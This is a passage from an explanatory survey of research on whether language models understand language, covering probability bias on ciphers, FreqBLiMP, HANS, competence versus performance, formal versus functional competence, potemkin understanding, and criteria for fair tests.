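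Reasoning did not remove the effect of output probability. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the 45-point gap between them is slightly larger than GPT-4's 38-point gap. This does not mean that reasoning made the bias stronger, because GPT-4's scores on the hardest sentences were so low that its gap had less room to grow.

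OpenAI does not show o1's reasoning, but it reports the number of reasoning tokens. In all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens to form words from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same. Reasoning may therefore let a model compensate for a difficulty it still has, and measuring only accuracy would miss that difficulty.

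No published study repeats these tests on later reasoning models, and related evidence is limited. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a trial in which DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly, but only after repeatedly doubting its answer because the text "does not make sense in English." When encoding a message, which always produces gibberish, it worked out the steps correctly but gave a wrong final answer. Both results fit the prediction, but each comes from a single query. *CipherBank* (2025) found that the models it analyzed, including DeepSeek-R1, often got names wrong in two other ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a bias toward probable text could explain these errors, but the error counts do not separate probable names from improbable ones.

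Language models can produce correct answers that are improbable. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, whose solution could not have been in its training text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes this result and reports that researchers on both sides of the debate accept that failures found in smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones. It is unknown whether the models of late 2026 still decode probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones.

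### How far probability explains failures on constructed sentences

Experimenters often build test sentences that hardly anyone would write, so one might expect a text predictor to fail on them because they are improbable. This explanation works well when the correct answer is also improbable. It fits the errors on nested sentences about absurd events and on negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where the most probable answer is wrong.

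It works less well when only the input is improbable. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP with words of different frequencies. The typical noun, verb or adjective occurs about 11 times per million words of text in the version with common words, and about once in 14 million in the version with the rarest words. One of the rare pairs contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with the same sentence using *lolled* in place of *lugged*, which is ungrammatical because *loll* takes no object.

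As the words became rarer, every model gave the sentences lower probabilities. The logarithm of the probability per word fell by 2.58 on average from the most common words to the rarest. If these are natural logarithms, each word became about 13 times less likely, and a six-word sentence about five million times less likely. But the accuracy of the seven pretrained models, which had roughly 4 to 72 billion parameters, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Both sentences in a pair contain rare words, so the drop in probability largely cancels out when researchers compare them.

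This result fits the more careful argument in *Embers of Autoregression* better than the view that models fail on a sentence simply because it is improbable. *Embers of Autoregression* argues that a rare input causes trouble only if the task depends on something a model has to learn from experience with that particular input. The largest losses in FreqBLiMP were on tasks of this kind, such as judging whether *loll* takes an object, which a model can't do without having learned about that verb. Agreement, which a model can check from word endings, held up well and sometimes improved.

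The wording of a prompt may matter more when a model has to work out an answer. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models do better at mathematics and translation when a prompt uses more frequent wording. Its mathematical argument shows only that models give such wording a higher probability. The evidence that such wording leads to better answers comes from the paper's experiments.

BERT's results on HANS are a clearer example of a failure that text probability does not predict. The two halves of the test use the same vocabulary and similar sentences, so if improbable sentences had been the problem, BERT should have done badly on both. It failed only where the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. Answer frequency can't explain the difference either, because the three labels are about equally common in MNLI.

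The text-probability explanation also covers HANS if it includes the probability of a label given some feature of the input. In MNLI, complete word overlap makes "entailment" the probable label. The same reasoning covers Tülu 3's denial that Franklin invented the lightning rod. But with this wider explanation, researchers can't tell where a model will fail just from knowing that it predicts words. They also have to find out which features go with which answers in its training data, as the HANS team did for MNLI.

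## What a failure or a pass shows about linguistic understanding

McCoy and colleagues concluded from HANS that models trained on MNLI choose labels by word overlap. Other researchers have drawn a much broader conclusion from similar tests, that language models do not understand language. Inferring a lack of understanding from a failure requires additional premises, as does inferring understanding when a later model passes the same test, and some of these premises are doubtful.

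### The argument from failure

The argument against understanding has four steps:

1. A system that understands a construction, such as the passive, answers correctly about new sentences that contain it.
2. The model answers incorrectly about controlled sentences that contain the construction.
3. So the model does not understand the construction.
4. So its correct answers on natural text came from something else, such as a heuristic.

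The first premise is too strong, because people who understand the passive still make mistakes with it. More accurately, a system that understands a construction answers correctly unless something interferes, such as a lapse of attention or an unclear question. Anyone using the argument then has to show that no such interference caused the errors.

The second premise depends on which answers the researchers count as correct. Given a sentence about a man who hunted while a deer ran into the woods, GPT-5 inferred that the man was hunting the deer. The researchers counted this as an error, but most people draw the same conclusion.

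Step 3 treats understanding as all or nothing, but a model can learn part of a distinction, as BERT did with *because* and *unless*.

Step 4 may be true but matter little. Pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic are very rare in MNLI, so we can't tell from a model's failure on them how it handles the other pairs. To identify the particular heuristic a model uses, researchers also need to show that the heuristic predicts which items the model gets wrong, as the overlap heuristic did on HANS.

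### Competence and performance in people and machines

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of *swim* and has made a slip. Someone who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know the rule but lack the working memory to apply it. But an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

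Psychologists already do this when they study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When babies only had to watch a puppet show, they stared longer at objects that floated without support. This suggests they did expect objects to fall.

The same approach can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this might be because of the shape of their vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

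Firestone makes three recommendations, based on studies of image recognition. Each has a counterpart in the language experiments.

| Recommendation | Example from image recognition | Example from language |
|---|---|---|
| Give machines human limits | Altered images that fooled networks with a simulated retina also fooled people who saw them briefly | Timkey and colleagues limited how many parse trees a model could keep |
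| Give people machine limits | When people had to label meaningless patterns from a short list, they chose the network's label more often than chance | Gulordava and colleagues had Italian speakers choose between the same two word forms as the models |
| Adapt the task to each | Networks lost the ability to recognize shrinking image fragments abruptly, as people do, once researchers chose fragments that suited networks | Lampinen gave models example sentences because people had received instructions |

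Some differences remain after such adjustments. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another. People find the same-or-different task trivial, and both people and networks had only two answers to choose from. Firestone therefore considers this a real difference between people and those networks.

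Another of Firestone's examples fits the distinction less well. Many networks labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. After training on images in which texture no longer revealed the category, they went by shape. Firestone takes this to mean that the networks could have used shape but didn't need to. But training changes the information a network has. Being able to learn Mandarin doesn't mean that an English speaker already knows it. Success after a change in the prompt is better evidence that a model already had the information than success after more training. BERT's recovery on HANS came from training, so the claim that it already had the syntactic information needs other support, such as how few examples the recovery took.

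*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, and lists three possible reasons for a gap between what a model knows and what it does. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it spontaneously, or represent the relevant facts without connecting them to its choice of action. One suggestion is that models use the ability only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem.

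*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measured gaps of this kind. In the most extreme case, a Llama model recognized mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that knowledge. On other tests, the gap was small or reversed. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on one set of multi-step questions from 38.0% to 66.5% for a Qwen model and from 40.9% to 61.5% for Llama. The models' parameters did not change, so their original scores understated what they could do. However, the examples may have supplied a step that the models would not have produced without them.

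Some people argue that language models are irrelevant to theories of competence because they capture only performance, the patterns in what people happen to write. Millière calls this premature, because researchers can control what a model learns from and intervene on its internal workings to test whether it has learned something more abstract than patterns of usage.

### Formal and functional competence

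Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, including how words combine. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Mahowald and colleagues do not use *competence* in Chomsky's sense because, they say, competence in that sense is often hard to separate from performance in both people and models.

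Their main evidence for the division comes from studies of the brain. The language network responds when people read or listen to sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after brain damage can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a system that is good at language must be good at thinking, or that one that is bad at thinking must be bad at language.

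Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to people in formal competence in English but uneven in functional competence. Their examples of functional weakness, such as GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition, are now out of date, since a reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026. The distinction is still useful for deciding what a constructed test measures. They count combining word meanings into sentence meanings as formal competence, so most of the tests covered so far mainly measure formal competence, though many also require something else.

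| Test | Formal competence it requires | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing probabilities in BLiMP | Recognizing the grammatical sentence | Very little |
| Passives in HANS | Working out who acted on whom | Knowing what counts as entailment |
| "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" | Interpreting *not* | Knowing some geography |
| Nested sentences about absurd events | Matching nouns with verbs | Setting aside what usually happens |
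| "Did the man hunt the deer?" | Finding the subject of *ran* | Deciding how much to infer |

A wrong answer on any of the last four could be explained by either column. A controlled comparison can often show which explanation is right. For example, if a model answers the ordinary question about Spain correctly but fails on the negated one, the failure probably isn't due to a lack of geographical knowledge.

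The boundary between formal and functional competence is not always clear. Mahowald and colleagues report that models recognize the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics," but can have trouble inferring from such a sentence that if the syntax has improved, the semantics has too. They present this as good formal competence with weak functional competence. But the inference depends on what the construction means, and they classify that kind of meaning as formal. Failing to make the inference could therefore count as a failure of either competence.

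Researchers also disagree about whether the brain separates formal and functional linguistic abilities so neatly, and the evidence from models is mixed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in each of five models. A circuit is a small part of a network, generally no more than 5% of it, that can do a task when researchers disable the rest.

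The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, but also little with each other, so the models had no single part for grammar. However, a circuit for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, so the formal circuits may still work in similar ways. The low overlap is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from a failure on one construction, because the failure may come from a part of the model that other constructions hardly use.

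*Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* (2026) followed a model through training. Between about 5 and 13 billion tokens of text, its sentences became acceptable and its representations began to predict activity in one half of the brain better than in the other. Scores on mathematics and common-sense tests did not show the same transition. This fits the idea that formal competence develops separately, but harder tasks might take longer to learn even if they used the same mechanisms.

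### What unstable answers show

The sceptics include Dentella, Leivada, Elliot Murphy and Gary Marcus, who worked together on the 40 comprehension questions. They argue that models lack an operation for composing meaning, and one of their main reasons is that models' answers are unstable.

The argument is strongest when it starts from the principle of compositionality. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that, under this principle, a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. This would explain how people understand sentences they have never seen before. A system that worked out meanings this way should reach the same meaning every time it reads the same sentence. If its answers change when someone repeats the question, something other than the sentence's meaning must be influencing them. Limited memory is an unlikely explanation, because the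 texts were short and the models had every word available.

The sceptics can also object to explaining errors as failures of performance, because if every error counts as a performance error, no result could show that a model lacks competence. This objection has force unless the defender names a specific obstacle and predicts what will happen without it. Lampinen's experiment with added examples meets that standard.

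Still, unstable answers are weak evidence that an operation is missing altogether. A model that picks its words at random according to their probabilities will give varying answers whenever it assigns substantial probability to both "yes" and "no." It may split the probability this way because it has not composed the meaning, or because it is unsure whether a hug is mutual. An operation that works for some structures and not others would also produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes failing a task outright from doing it adequately but unreliably, and calls the second a robustness issue.

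The opposing group, which includes Hu, Mahowald and Goldberg and colleagues, argues that a poor test can make a model seem to lack an ability that it has. The group also argues that people fail too, and since nobody concludes from this that they do not understand their own language, the same error rate should not count against a model. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

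Human errors can excuse a model's errors only if the two are similar. On HANS, people's mistakes did not follow the overlap heuristic as the models' did, so the excuse does not hold. The argument is much stronger for the question about the hunted deer, where people and models mostly gave the same "wrong" answer.

Improving a test until a model passes can overstate the model's ability. If a researcher tries ten prompts and reports only the best result, some of the gain may be luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting the score on another. Building a test from items that a model has already failed can bias the score in the opposite direction.

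### The argument from success

The argument for understanding has a similar structure. Only a system that understands the construction would pass the test, and the model passes, so the model understands the construction. The first premise is again the weak one.

A model may pass because it has trained on similar items. BERT passed HANS after training on similar examples, but it failed on some types of passive when those examples left them out. Mahowald and colleagues recommend finding out whether an improvement came from a general change, such as a larger model, or from training on the task itself. In the extreme case, the test items are in the training data. Outsiders usually can't check this for commercial models because companies keep the data secret.

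A model may also pass by a method that the test's designers did not think of, such as guessing SNLI labels without reading the premise. Tests for people need to guard only against the shortcuts that people use.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, express this idea formally. For a given concept, let *X* be the set of all relevant strings, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each string in *X* the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of strings for which the following holds:

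if *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who gets everything in *S* right must have the right concept. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets everything in *S* right but is wrong elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real villages.

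Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests made for people are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a test only has to detect the misunderstandings that models have, even if people never share them. A model whose answers implied that every line of a haiku has 20 syllables would be making a strange mistake, but an ordinary question about the number of syllables would still expose it.

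### How often models could define a concept but not use it

To look for potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognize examples, write their own, and edit examples to fit or not fit a concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and it recognized that they did not.

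The "potemkin rate" is the share of questions about a concept that a model answers wrongly after defining the concept correctly. For recognition questions, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this share so that random guessing would give a rate of 1.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

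The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticizes the doubling for making the numbers look larger. It halves all three rates, but according to Mancoridis and colleagues, only the recognition rate was doubled.

The post's more serious objection is that the study did not give people the same tasks. Students can memorize a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that people who understand the concepts would not make the mistakes listed in the paper, but they support this with examples rather than measurements. Some target answers may also be debatable, since experts had to judge whether comments from a Reddit forum showed particular psychological biases. Without human scores, we can't tell how many errors come from difficult or ambiguous items. The post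 still accepts the results as some evidence of poor generalization and suggests that people would probably make fewer errors.

In case a correct definition was not enough, Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to several recognition questions before they counted a concept as apparently understood. This improved the results only modestly. However, their criterion for real understanding was ten further correct answers. A model that was right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>) if the questions were independent, so even a good model could score poorly.

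Two other experiments do not need a human comparison, because they check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, in less than 2%. (These percentages are half the reported scores, which had been doubled.) In the other experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. On average, the grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases.

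Mancoridis and colleagues call the result of the grading experiment a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may also wrongly approve its own mistakes. But a disagreement could come from a slip in calculation or an ambiguous question, so it is better to treat the figure as a measure of inconsistency. The two experiments also rank the models differently. In the grading experiment, o3-mini gave unexpected grades in 33% of cases, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. A single general failure to grasp concepts would not easily explain this reversal.

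The study shows that whether these models could define a concept correctly was a poor guide to whether they could use it. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and there are no published results for models from late 2026.

### What a fair test needs

To support a claim of understanding, a test needs to pair each difficult sentence with a matched baseline sentence that has the same question and target answer. If the claim is about both people and models, each group needs to be tested on both versions. The difference between the scores on the two versions is then more informative than either score alone, unless the scores are so high or so low that no difference could appear.

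People and models also need equivalent conditions, including similar instructions, examples, possible answers and access to the text. Where this is impossible, researchers can follow Firestone and vary the limits to see whether the difference shrinks. They should measure human performance as carefully as model performance. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for doing so.

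Measuring the same ability in several ways helps show why a model fails. If the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one but answers questions about it wrongly, the cause may be the question or how the model uses what it has learned. If probing finds no trace of the distinction in the model's representations, it is more likely that the model lacks the knowledge. If probing does find the distinction, changing the representation can show whether the model uses it.

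The items should be new, preferably written after the model's training data ends. Mancoridis and colleagues did this by taking some of their literary examples from recent poetry competitions. Putting new words in an old template is not enough, so a test of the passive, for instance, should include types of passive missing from any examples used to train the model for the test.

When researchers train a model for the test, they need to repeat the training, because runs that differ only in random choices can score very differently. When they test a finished model, they need to do the equivalent by repeating each question and varying its wording.

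A test that meets these conditions can support a claim about the constructions it covers. To support a claim of general understanding, a test needs to cover many constructions, chosen not only from the mistakes people make. Teachers know from long experience how students go wrong, which helps them write exams that are hard to pass without understanding. Researchers know much less about how models go wrong, and models' mistakes can change with each new training method.
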